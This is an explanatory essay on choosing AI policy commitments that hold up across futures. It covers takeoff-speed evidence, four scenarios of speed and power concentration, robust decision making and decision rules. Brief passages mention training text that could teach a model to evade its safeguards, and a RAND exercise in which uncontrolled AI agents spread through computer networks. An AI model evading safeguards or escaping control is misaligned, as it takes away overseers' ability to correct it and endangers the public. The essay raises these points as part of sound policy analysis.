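# AI policy commitments that hold up across very different futures

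## What does it mean for a commitment to hold up across AI futures?

Governments and companies are making long-lasting decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) while experts disagree about how fast the technology will advance and who will control it. A commitment is a law, treaty, fund, institution or public promise that its makers intend to bind future decisions, such as a law founding a regulator or a company's promise not to release certain systems. A commitment holds up across AI futures if it does acceptably well in very different worlds, even if it is not the best policy in any of them.

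The futures considered here are mostly those after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research institution RAND, uses almost the same definition, and the one in OpenAI's founding charter is close. Some other definitions require AI to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task, or to be able to automate nearly all of AI research. The choice of definition affects policy. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 wargames recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected to have.

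AGI is also hard to write into law because people may be unable to observe when it arrives. A capability can exist inside the company that developed it for some time before customers use it, and longer still before it affects employment or military power. Drafters therefore look for a measurable stand-in. A common one is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. Sarma and colleagues consider it a crude guide because the same amount of compute can yield systems of different ability, and because a threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

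Deep uncertainty underlies all of this. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces produce outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. A poker player faces ordinary uncertainty, since she can calculate her odds (Davis, 2012). AI policy is deeply uncertain in all three ways. Researchers dispute whether AI that speeds up AI research would set off an accelerating loop or run into bottlenecks. They give very different odds for AGI by any particular year. A security official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast but want different responses to it. More data may not settle these disputes, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same evidence, often reach very different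 conclusions.

### Too early or too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge still thought control was possible. He wanted decisions that people can easily correct, technologies that still perform tolerably after a mistake, and enough alternatives that society never depends on a single one.

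Legal scholars describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is devoted to this problem. Andrew Askland's introduction gives privacy law as an example. Drafters write rules for current information technology, and the practices they meant to restrain soon fall outside the rules' wording.

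The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. A faster parliament would ease the pacing problem but do little about Collingridge's dilemma, because even if it could legislate overnight, it still wouldn't know what to legislate early in a technology's development.

AI policy has examples of both. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass while the technology kept changing, and Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* expects it to be hard to amend. Ignorance is the larger obstacle in a case Watney describes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Two or three years earlier, he recalls, the consensus among AI safety specialists was that developers should include research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) in their models' training text,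 so that the models would understand what people wanted of them. The emerging view is now the opposite, because the same text can teach a model how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring companies to follow the earlier consensus would have made them do something that many of the same specialists now advise against, and drafting it faster would not have helped.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give an older example of a rule that came too soon. The United States passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost at once. But they also reject waiting for certainty. Governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. If they start only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

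Some lawyers think the worry that law lags behind technology is misplaced. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, disputes the common belief that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and argues that the greater danger is what hasty law may do to the future. An essay in Lawfare similarly argues that the pacing problem pressures governments to choose between premature regulation and endless study, and that premature regulation does more damage because legal mistakes are hard to correct.

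The strength of this objection depends on which mistakes are harder to undo. A bad rule that lapses by itself, or that a regulator can easily amend, does far less harm than the critics fear, and some harms from waiting may be permanent. The objection also applies much less to hiring experts or building a testing laboratory than to rules that forbid or require things. Winter and Bullock share the critics' dislike of premature rules but still want governments to spend heavily on preparation, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. The history they cite can't settle the disagreement because it consists largely of hand-picked single cases. In their own essay, Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power as a warning against too much regulation and nuclear weapons as proof that some technologies need it.

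Sarma and colleagues compare preparing for AGI too early with preparing too late. If a government prepares for AGI to arrive in the early 2030s and it arrives in 2050, little money or effort seems wasted, because evaluation laboratories and technical staff are useful in the meantime. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards. This asymmetry seems to favour acting early, but the drawbacks of doing so are easy to overlook. Compliance expenses favour large incumbents over start-ups, restrictions on openly available models can leave power with a few leading laboratories, and nobody can count the inventions that never happened. The argument from asymmetry can also justify almost any amount of precaution if pushed far enough. The researchers propose looking first for measures worth having on either timetable, and stating openly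 which others make sense only if AGI is near or only if it is far off.

### Robustness, adaptiveness and flexibility

According to Sarma and colleagues, strategy under this kind of uncertainty requires flexibility, adaptiveness and robustness. These terms come from military planning. Davis (2007) made them the watchwords of American defence planning in *Rethinking Defense Planning*, and five years later he called them the "FARness principle", after their initials. He also noted that RAND authors often say "robust" when they mean all three, which still causes confusion.

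The simplest sense is robustness, which means succeeding across a wide range of futures. Davis's 2012 paper illustrates it with a chart whose two axes represent two uncertain factors, so that each point is a possible future. Strategies A and B both succeed in the future that planners treat as standard. A soon fails as conditions move away from that point, while B succeeds, or at least has a chance, over a much larger part of the chart. B is therefore more robust, but an analyst who tested both strategies only against the standard case would miss the difference. In AI policy, the usual example is a public body that tests advanced models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its measurements are useful whether progress is fast or slow and whether one company leads or twenty do. Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a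 fully capable centre would cost about $84 million a year and sees essentially no downside. That assessment is a little too favourable, because a testing body takes time to build. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest AI timelines, many such preparations would not be ready in time.

Adaptiveness is the capacity to change course when circumstances turn out differently than expected. Policymakers can write some of it into a policy in advance. For example, a law could require developers to report their largest training runs, and require the regulator to reconsider the scheme once AI systems carry out more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that same threshold as a sign that plans built on slow progress need revision. Nobody can specify every change beforehand, and for the changes that can't be specified, Davis recommends general capabilities and an agile organisation.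 *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from the Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University, proposes adaptive regulation as the default for every emerging technology, because regulators start with little information and the technology they regulate keeps changing.

Flexibility is the ability to use an asset for a purpose other than the one that justified it, whereas adaptiveness is the ability to pursue the same purpose by different means. Watney proposes a reserve of engineers with security clearances who can move quickly from the leading AI companies into public service and back. A government might create the reserve to test models for dangerous knowledge of biology, then find two years later that it needs the same people to repair hospital software or check another country's compliance with a treaty.

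A policy can have one of these qualities and lack the others. A reporting law that raises its compute threshold every year is adaptive, but it fails if someone learns to build dangerous systems with very little compute. A talent reserve is flexible, but a hostile government could abolish it in a single budget. Sarma and colleagues think flexibility and adaptiveness matter most right now, because even sound fixed investments will not be enough if AI develops faster than expected. Their report synthesizes other people's forecasts, and language models wrote most of its prose under human review, so it is better evidence of where the debate stands than of what AI will do.

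These ideas are harder to apply to commitments than to defence planning. In the RAND work, Davis wrote for the US Department of Defense, a single organisation that can revise its own plans when it likes. A commitment has other parties, who rely on it and may have given something up in return, and the easier it is to revise, the less it is worth to them. A treaty that any signatory could change alone would bind nobody. Much of the work of designing a commitment is deciding which parts may change, on what evidence, and by whose decision.

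### Where the question came from

The modern form of this question comes from long-term policy analysis at RAND. Lempert and colleagues worked at a centre that RAND founded in 2001 to study the longer-range future. Forecasters had failed so publicly, for example over the peaceful end of the Cold War, that few people believed anyone could analyse the distant future credibly. Lempert and colleagues proposed asking which actions today are consistent with long-term interests, instead of trying to predict the long term. A policy tuned to a best guess may fail when the guess is wrong, so they looked for near-term strategies that perform reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. Their method, robust decision making, uses computers to test strategies in very large numbers of scenarios. They also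 observed that robust strategies are often adaptive, which helps explain why people blur the two terms.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came at the matter from political philosophy. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), which they first drafted in 2016, they assume that superintelligence will arrive, meaning general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities, and ask what governments should then want. People with different ideologies will not agree on the answer. They might still agree on the direction in which superintelligence should move their views. Let *X* be the emphasis someone thinks the state should now give to economic equality, and let *Y* stand for the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. The task is to find a function *f* such that the right emphasis in those circumstances is

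*f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*).

In the simplest case, *f* adds a fixed amount. Suppose a libertarian gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10, a social democrat gives it 7, and the circumstances justify adding 1. They move to 3 and 8. They disagree as much as before, but both have reason to support a step towards more equality. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. The paper calls its method the "vector field" approach because the points are political positions and the arrows are the changes that superintelligence would justify. With a more complicated function, everyone might have reason to care less about some dimensions of inequality and more about others.

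The method works only if the arrows show some pattern. If superintelligence had a different and unrelated implication for every ideology, *f* would be just a lookup table, and each camp would have to do its own analysis. Bostrom and colleagues argue that there are patterns. For example, most people's goals give them reason to put more effort into safety when a technology carries more than a very small risk of human extinction, and to worry more about races in which developers cut corners to be first. They leave out any change that nobody would want once everyone adopted it. If superintelligence gave each of two rivals a stronger motive to attack the other, they would not recommend that both attack more. They offer a list of desirable properties and acknowledge that turning these into concrete policies needs further work.

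Their approach tests policy aims against many values but assumes a single future, in which superintelligence arrives. A commitment made in 2026 also has to hold up across different futures. Conflicts over values, as Watney points out, have to go through democratic politics, and no benchmark will settle them. But many disagreements over AI policy are really about which future is coming, and a government can hedge against that uncertainty.

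The need for commitments that hold up across different AI futures has grown during 2026. By early in the year, surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. Predicted timelines have shortened again since then, while the major bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) in the US Congress are still proposals.

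Two unknowns matter most for whether a commitment made now will hold. The first is how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. This could take two years or less, or a decade or more with stalls along the way, and it is the time people have to notice and correct mistakes. The second is who controls advanced AI. One state or a few firms may come to control most of it, or control may spread among many. This determines who would have to keep a promise and who could make them keep it.

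## How different could the worlds after AGI be?

### How fast AI could improve

AI forecasters often confuse when AGI will arrive with takeoff speed, which is how long AI then takes to far surpass human researchers. If AGI arrives in 2029, getting much beyond it might take another fifteen years, while if it arrives in 2045, that might take only one.

The case for a fast takeoff starts with AI's ability to do a growing part of AI research. Researchers look for ways to get more capable AI from the same chips, write code to try them, and run experiments to see which help. If AI does more of this work, better AI arrives sooner and does more still, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Several things could slow this loop. Experiments need compute, so a laboratory with ten times as many ideas can't test them all on its existing hardware. A long training run takes weeks, no matter how capable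 its designer is. The easy discoveries also run out, and each further gain takes more work than the last.

Until 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence about this loop. Then staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked for eleven weeks between August and October inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions but only some of their reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

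METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR thinks this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

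METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The second finding matters a great deal for takeoff speed, but outsiders cannot verify it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so their growth rates add up:

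*g* = *g*<sub>compute</sub> + *g*<sub>software</sub>.

If *g* doubles and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast. For example, if software used to supply half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. But software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour (*L*) and compute for experiments (*K*). In a simple model that gives them equal importance,

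*g*<sub>software</sub> ∝ *L*<sup>1/2</sup> × *K*<sup>1/2</sup>.

If *K* doesn't change, *L* has to grow by the square of the speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra settles on about ten. Anthropic's employees have informally put the factor at about twelve. In a METR staff note from July, Kwa (2026) reasoned more cautiously and reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but code is only part of research, so he concluded that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

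Cotra's calculation is weakest in its assumption about *K*. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. In this model, tripling the pace of software progress takes about seven times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only three times as much if the two grow together. By his accounting, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the chips that run experiments, so this does not fully answer him. If he is right, chips still limit the speed of takeoff, and governments could use that limit.

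### What forecasters expect

METR's report quickly changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project is the group behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. At that point even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

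Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's publication. They all forecast that this AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model's median is February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate of current acceleration.

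The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them start from the same company's recent data. The forecasters also say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source. They have both underestimated and overestimated progress before. In August, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer for November. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

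Surveys give much later dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who publish on AI, whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar but also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before. These respondents answered long before the evidence from Anthropic, so the survey is a better guide to how unstable expert opinion is than to when AGI will come.

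### Why the economy might change slowly anyway

Those 69 years reflect the distinction between inventing a technology and putting it to use, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made central to the debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society, but only as people build useful products from it and organisations rearrange their work around those products, which takes much longer than the invention itself.

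Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), came out in November 2026, on the same day as the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms. In their example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so patients benefit sooner only if someone also finds a faster way to test drugs. They also doubt that AI can yet do the kind of research that a fast takeoff requires. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a program can check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers from scratch, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

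That last finding is compatible with METR's, because METR mostly measured well-specified tasks. The two sides differ over whether progress on checkable tasks is enough to keep the loop going. If someone must still choose which problems are worth working on, and AI remains poor at choosing, human judgement becomes the bottleneck and takeoff slows. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) accepted that his framework might stop applying after a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

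His case is stronger for the economy as a whole than for the AI laboratories. An AI company can start using its own new model the day it works, without a clinical trial or a licensing board's approval. A few laboratories could therefore go through a fast takeoff while hospitals, courts and building sites stayed much the same.

### Who could end up in control

Recursive self-improvement tends to concentrate power over advanced AI. If progress doubles in speed, a developer that stays six months ahead of its rivals is ahead by as much progress as a year used to bring. Control of scarce chips and data centres also concentrates power, while theft and publication spread it more widely. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough chips run the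 model. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

Humans could also lose control to the AI systems themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's computer networks. Participants playing senior American officials favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, and they concluded that the United States had no plan for such an attack.

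*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research drives rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data and AI becomes a set of cheap, narrow tools. In Big AI, crises over deepfakes push the United States to restrict open models, and a few firms take over the market with capable agents that still need human oversight.

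CFG stopped adding material in April 2025, and part of its scenario set is already out of date. In the Plateau scenario, progress flattens by late 2026, but METR found it was speeding up at that point. A slow future is still possible, but progress would first have to stall, for instance because money or chips run short or the research loop stops compounding.

### Four scenarios

Takeoff can be slow (a decade or more) or fast (two years or less), and power can be dispersed or concentrated in one state or a few firms, which gives four scenarios. The entries below are inferences from how governments and markets work today, since nobody has data on any of these worlds.

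| Scenario | Who can legislate, tax and enforce | Warning | Bargaining power of workers and weaker states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and dispersed | Most governments, by ordinary means, except against models that people copy freely | Years, in public view | Labour that employers still need; a choice of AI suppliers |
| Slow and concentrated | Mainly the leading firms' home governments, and less so as they come to depend on those firms | Years, perhaps with no single alarming event | Labour, but less each year; access to markets, energy and parts of the chip supply chain |
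| Fast and dispersed | National executives using emergency powers, effective only if the main powers act together | Months, from many sources | Rivals looking for allies; physical and licensed work that AI is slow to take over |
| Fast and concentrated | The government that hosts the leading developer, if it acts early | Months or less, and insiders know first | Votes, chip factories and nuclear weapons, all of which may lose their force |

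The slow and dispersed world is the easiest to govern, but it isn't necessarily safe. CFG's Plateau scenario never reaches AGI and has two very different endings. In one, people have time to adapt and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, a late breakthrough leads a company to release a strong model's weights with protections against misuse. Outsiders remove the protections, and ransomware attacks overwhelm shops and local governments. Several governments then ban the publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but they can't recall the copies already in circulation. In a world like this, humans would probably lose control of individual systems fairly often, but they would be much less likely to lose control altogether, because other people would have systems of similar strength and there would be time to correct faults.

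If progress is slow but power is concentrated, collecting taxes looks easy at first, because most of the profit goes to a few large companies that are easy to find. It gets harder as governments come to depend on those companies. A government that runs its hospitals and armed forces on a company's systems may hesitate to send it a large tax bill or enforce a safety rule that would interrupt service. In one of the endings of Big AI, even governments can't challenge the firms. Other countries can tax local sales or offer access to their markets as a group, but each has little leverage alone. Developers would have years to test their systems, so AI could well stay under human control. But that control might belong to a few executives and their investors, and an AI that obeyed them faithfully would not protect anyone else.

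In a fast and dispersed takeoff, several companies and states would be racing within months of each other. Legislation as slow as the EU's AI Act would still be in committee when takeoff ended. A government's executive branch could act sooner, but if one major developer ignored a limit, it would mostly handicap the others. But secrets would be hard to keep with so many developers, and weaker states could get help from one power by threatening to turn to another. Workers' position would depend heavily on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow. If they are, a strike by nurses or electricians would still matter well after AI had overtaken the best researchers. Control over AI looks most fragile in this scenario, because every developer would have a reason to cut back on safety work to keep up, and a serious failure by any one of them could release something like the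 agents in the RAND exercise.

The fast and concentrated world leaves the least time and the fewest people able to act. Outsiders would miss much of the warning. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, and the acceleration became clear only once METR added unreleased models. The host government could inspect the leading developer, or take it over, while the government was still more powerful. It is doubtful that it could do so a year later, when parliaments and foreign governments might be passing laws they could not enforce. But CFG suggests that a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors could spend more of that time on alignment, and that governments would find it easier to intervene. If the leader's safeguards failed, though, no rival system would be strong enough to contain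 the result. Even if they held, whoever commanded the AI might be almost as hard to remove.

### What a two-by-two grid leaves out

CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, treating each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations. It discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. Several of its questions don't fit on a grid of speed and power, including whether anyone has a reliable way to align systems that humans can no longer check, whether the United States and China are in an open arms race, and whether at least twenty countries, including both of them, have agreed to binding limits on development. Such an agreement would change both fast scenarios considerably, because inspectors would already be at work when takeoff began.

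Even nine questions don't cover every future. CFG left out worlds in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable and thought misuse mattered more for policy, but it didn't claim that the omitted worlds were unlikely. A government that planned only with these scenarios could underrate the benefits of open models.

The grid also omits a five-year takeoff, which would be too fast for most treaties but slow enough for one or two elections. It groups a state with a handful of firms as the same kind of controller, although citizens of a democracy can vote out their government but have no vote on a company's board. Each scenario also stays fixed, while power can shift partway through. If thieves published a leading developer's weights, a concentrated world could become a dispersed one within days, and any promise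 that relied on that developer's cooperation would then cover only part of the problem.

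## How can a policy be chosen when nobody agrees on the odds?

Analysts usually compare policies by estimating how likely each future is, multiplying a policy's result in each future by that likelihood, and adding up the products. A car insurer can do this because it has records of millions of drivers. Nobody has such records for the four scenarios, and forecasters disagree too widely to supply the odds.

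Robust decision making, the method Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, reverses the usual order of analysis by starting with policies that people are already proposing and looking for the conditions in which each would fail. The parties then argue about those conditions instead of the whole future, and some of their disagreements turn out not to affect the choice.

### How the method works

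*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), explains the method through Robalino and Lempert's (2000) study of climate policy. The analysts first framed the problem by settling their goals, which policies to compare, what they were unsure about, and how all of these were connected. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, and a combination of the two. To connect the policies to results, they built a simulation in which many energy users choose technologies and learn from one another's experience. Those choices affect the economy and the climate, which then affect the next round of choices.

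They then ran the policies through many simulated futures. Some inputs were well known, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation. For others, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth, the evidence gave only a range. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest.

The third step was to find where each policy failed. Robalino and Lempert measured failure by regret, meaning how far a policy fell short of the best available policy in the same future. They narrowed the uncertain inputs to the five that mattered most to the decision. The tax alone did best, by a small margin, if climate damage was small and markets spread new technology smoothly. The combination did better in most other conditions.

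Once analysts know where a policy fails, they can redesign it and test it again. They often add a measure that takes effect only if a warning sign appears. In the climate study, the subsidy ended automatically once the technology had either caught on or clearly failed. Robalino and Lempert also used a computer to vary the remaining inputs and look for futures that would overturn their conclusion, and it found none.

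In the last step, Robalino and Lempert compared the trade-offs. Lempert and colleagues have written that the method does not determine the best strategy, and it usually ends in a chart. Robalino and Lempert's chart plotted the probability of severe climate damage against the probability that markets would spread technology badly, and it marked where each policy was preferable. The combination was better whenever both probabilities were moderate or large. A sceptic about climate damage could see how low they would have to put the probability of severe damage to prefer the tax alone.

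### The Colorado River

Water planners use these methods more than almost anyone, because dams last for generations and nobody can predict rainfall decades ahead. The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. The operating rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The federal study of what should replace them, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), concedes that two decades of measures were not robust enough to stop the reservoirs from declining.

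The bureau published a draft of this study in January 2026. The study modelled 1,200 possible futures for the river, according to *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators* (McNeece, 2026). The engineering magazine ENR reports that the bureau compared the options by how often they kept the reservoirs above set levels. This test is practical because a dam's turbines and outlets stop working properly when the water falls too low, whatever the average level over the century.

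The analysis led the bureau to stop counting on the river's flow recovering soon, a change that a coalition welcomed in its comment on the draft, published by Audubon (2026). The coalition read the results as proof that temporary emergency measures could not work in the long run. The bureau's final study, in July, found several ways to balance water deliveries against storage if conditions improve, but it also found that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs. A search for a robust policy can therefore show that none of the options considered is robust.

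The simulations did not determine the final choice, however. The bureau had hoped for long-term rules that all seven states supported, but four years of talks failed to produce them. It cited that failure as its reason for proposing a ten-year framework with fixed outer limits, within which officials will write new operating rules about every two years. The Interior Department (2026) adopted the framework on 21 August, a few weeks after both lakes began hitting record lows. Analysts can show negotiators where each option fails, but the negotiators may still disagree about who should go without water.

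### Four decision rules

Once analysts know how each policy performs in each future, someone has to choose. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the score of policy *a* in future *s*, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability of that future. The expected value of a policy is its average score, weighted by probability:

EV(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*).

The other three rules do without probabilities. Maximin picks the policy with the best worst case, which is the one with the highest value of

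min<sub>*s*</sub> *u*(*a*, *s*).

Minimax regret starts from the regret of each policy in each future,

*r*(*a*, *s*) = max<sub>*b*</sub> *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *b* ranges over all the policies on offer. It picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Satisficing sets a pass mark *t* and asks whether *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *t*. In the robust version, the chosen policy is the one that passes in the most futures.

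The table below applies these rules to three AI policies. The scores, out of 100, are only illustrative. "Strict rules now" means immediate limits on developers, which have serious drawbacks if AI develops slowly and is widely shared. "Wait" is excellent in that case but disastrous in a fast takeoff. "Build capacity with triggers" means hiring experts, building testing laboratories, and passing laws that take effect only if preset conditions are met. Its lowest score is for fast, concentrated progress, because the triggers may respond too late.

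| Policy | Slow, dispersed | Slow, concentrated | Fast, dispersed | Fast, concentrated | Worst case | Largest regret | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 30, 30, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 50 | 55 | 70 | 75 | 50 | 40 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Wait | 90 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 65 | 45 | 51 |
| Build capacity with triggers | 80 | 65 | 60 | 45 | 45 | 30 | 62.5 | 64.5 |

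Strict rules win under maximin because their worst score is 50, compared with 45 for capacity. Capacity wins under minimax regret because its largest regret is 30, compared with 40 for strict rules and 65 for waiting. Capacity and waiting have their largest regrets in the fast and concentrated scenario, where strict rules score 75, while strict rules have theirs in the slow and dispersed scenario. With equal weights, strict rules and capacity tie at 62.5. Giving each slow scenario 30% and each fast one 20% puts capacity ahead by four points, and reversing those weights puts strict rules ahead by four.

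The choice under satisficing depends on the pass mark. With a mark of 50, strict rules pass in all four scenarios and capacity in three. With a mark of 60, capacity still passes in three, but strict rules pass in only two. A government with no view on what counts as good enough cannot use satisficing.

The choice between strict rules and capacity comes down to one inequality. Numbering the scenarios from left to right, capacity has the higher expected value when

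3*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> > *p*<sub>3</sub> + 3*p*<sub>4</sub>.

If power is as likely to be concentrated as dispersed, whether takeoff is fast or slow, then building capacity beats strict rules whenever a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. Waiting beats both only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 6%. Two ministers who put that chance at 15% and 45% therefore don't need to agree on the odds, because both should build capacity. If their estimates were 45% and 55%, the disagreement would matter, because the second minister should choose strict rules instead.

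The ministers could also redesign the policy. Capacity does worst in the fast and concentrated scenario, so they might add an emergency power to halt training. Suppose this raises the score there from 45 to 60 but lowers it by five points in each of the other scenarios, because developers worry that the power will be misused. The new scores are 75, 60, 55 and 60. The average is still 62.5, but the worst case rises to 55 and the largest regret falls to 15, so the new version ranks first under both maximin and minimax regret. Someone who believes in the 30, 30, 20 and 20% weights gives up one point by accepting it instead of their favourite, and someone with the reverse weights gives up three. Both may think an agreement is worth that loss.

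### A rival to expected value, or a shortcut to it?

Lempert and colleagues accept expected value when the risks are well defined. They object to using it under deep uncertainty, where the policy that looks best on one estimate of the odds may be catastrophic on others that fit the evidence just as well. The philosopher John Broome reached the opposite conclusion about climate policy. Mogensen and Thorstad report that he agrees the evidence doesn't settle the odds, but still advises governments to maximise expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

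Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, can also argue that robust methods rely on unstated odds. With a pass mark of 60, capacity passes in three of the four scenarios. Preferring it for that reason amounts to treating the scenarios as equally likely and choosing the policy with the best chance of passing, which is 75%. When the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed a robustness measure in 1972, they pointed out that it gave the same answers as expected value with equal odds, if an acceptable result counts as 1 and any other as 0.

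Nor does it help to be unsure about the odds themselves. Suppose an analyst refuses to name one probability for a fast takeoff, but thinks 20% and 60% equally credible. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that such a person has a single probability after all, in this case

½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4.

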